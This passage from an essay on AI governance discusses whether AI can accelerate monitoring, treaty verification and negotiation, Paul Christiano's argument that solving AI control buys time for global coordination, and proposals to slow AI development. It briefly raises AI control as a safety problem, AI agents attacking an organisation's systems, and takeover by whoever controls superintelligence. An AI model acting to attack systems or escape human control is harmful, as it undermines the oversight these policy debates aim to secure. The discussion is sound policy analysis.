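The thought experiment about people who are awake for less than two hours a day leaves out the help AI could give them. Governments might use AI to monitor dangerous activity, check compliance with treaties and negotiate new ones. If AI sped up governance as much as technology, the gap between the two would not widen.

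Monitoring is the easiest of these to accelerate, because software can examine far more records than human officials can. Software can also speed up computer defense. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, replies in The Next Web that a criminal group can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Even with an excellent AI model, a hospital may need months to replace an old machine that keeps patients alive.

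Verification could improve too, but the same advances may also make cheating easier. Allison and Herzog (2025) describe this as a race between technologies that help inspectors detect nuclear weapons programs and technologies that help states build them. For agreements about AI itself, Toner thinks that features built into advanced chips might let the United States and China check each other's compliance, though these features need much more technical work. They would be most useful for monitoring the huge computing clusters at the frontier and would do little about a model that runs on a home computer.

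AI cannot easily shorten some slow parts of negotiation. Suppose an international agreement takes ten years, four for drafting and technical analysis and six for persuading governments and legislatures. If AI makes the drafting and analysis ten times faster, the agreement still takes 6.4 years. AI advisers might help governments find a compromise sooner, but each government would have to trust its advisers, and legislators would still need time to decide.

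MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to remove rules that needlessly prevent officials from using advanced AI, and to adopt tools for forecasting and negotiation before progress speeds up. They warn against leaving every problem to a future superintelligence, because some decisions will come before it exists and countries may be willing to share power only while none of them has superintelligence.

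AI could therefore make a High-tech Panopticon practical years before it helped rival governments agree to control a weapon, which would widen the gap Bostrom sees between domestic surveillance and international cooperation. Faster policing would also increase the danger of tyranny. MacAskill and Moorhouse count a takeover by the people who control superintelligence among the main risks of rapid progress.

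### Buying time for coordination

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered a related problem in *Handling destructive technology* (2016), a decade before the incidents of 2026. The essay answers the objection that solving "AI control" (making advanced AI do what people want) only delays disaster, because some other technology will eventually destroy a world that can't coordinate.

The world might learn to coordinate after advanced AI arrives but before the next destructive technology. In that case, solving AI control keeps civilization alive long enough for its institutions to catch up. The objection summarized in *Recent AI control posts* leaves out this possibility. It holds that if the world gets its "house in order" before dangerous AI arrives, nobody will be able to build the dangerous kind, so solving AI control in advance is unnecessary, and that if the world never does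 so, a later invention will destroy it anyway.

Suppose the world has a 20 per cent chance of coordinating before dangerous AI arrives and, if it fails, a 50 per cent chance of coordinating afterwards, before the next such technology. Solving AI control then raises the world's chance of survival from 20 per cent to 60 per cent (20 plus half of the remaining 80). If the later chance of coordinating is only 10 per cent, solving AI control raises the chance of survival to just 28 per cent.

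Christiano's reply therefore depends on a limited version of the adaptation objection, because delay has little value unless institutions use the extra time. Christiano thinks solving AI control is worthwhile even though global coordination will still be needed, and in the discussion of his summary he argues that powerful AI would make such coordination significantly easier. The governance record of 2026 only weakly supports that claim, because governments mostly used ordinary legal and diplomatic methods.

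In the same discussion, Christiano imagines a single authority with exclusive control over all technology invented after 1950. It could guard chip factories, data centers and chemical plants without watching everyone, because rebuilding such industries in secret would take hundreds of people. This would be much less intrusive than a High-tech Panopticon, but it would concentrate enormous power, and one commenter asked how anyone could remove such an authority from office. Christiano replied that he was describing a possibility, not recommending it. The approach would have to begin early, since guarding factories does nothing about the powerful computers and open-weight models that millions of people already have.

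Slowing AI development is a more direct way to buy time. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues for "building the brakes", meaning that governments should create the option to slow down in case stronger evidence shows they need to. The draft SAFE AI Act would create such a brake by letting the American government limit how fast capabilities grow.

Several of the strongest open-weight models come from China, so the effect of a slowdown by American companies alone would depend on whether Chinese developers rely on copying American advances. If they do, they would slow down too. Otherwise, they might catch up sooner and shorten the buffer between closed and open models. The American slowdown would then give the world little extra time unless China agreed to slow down as well.
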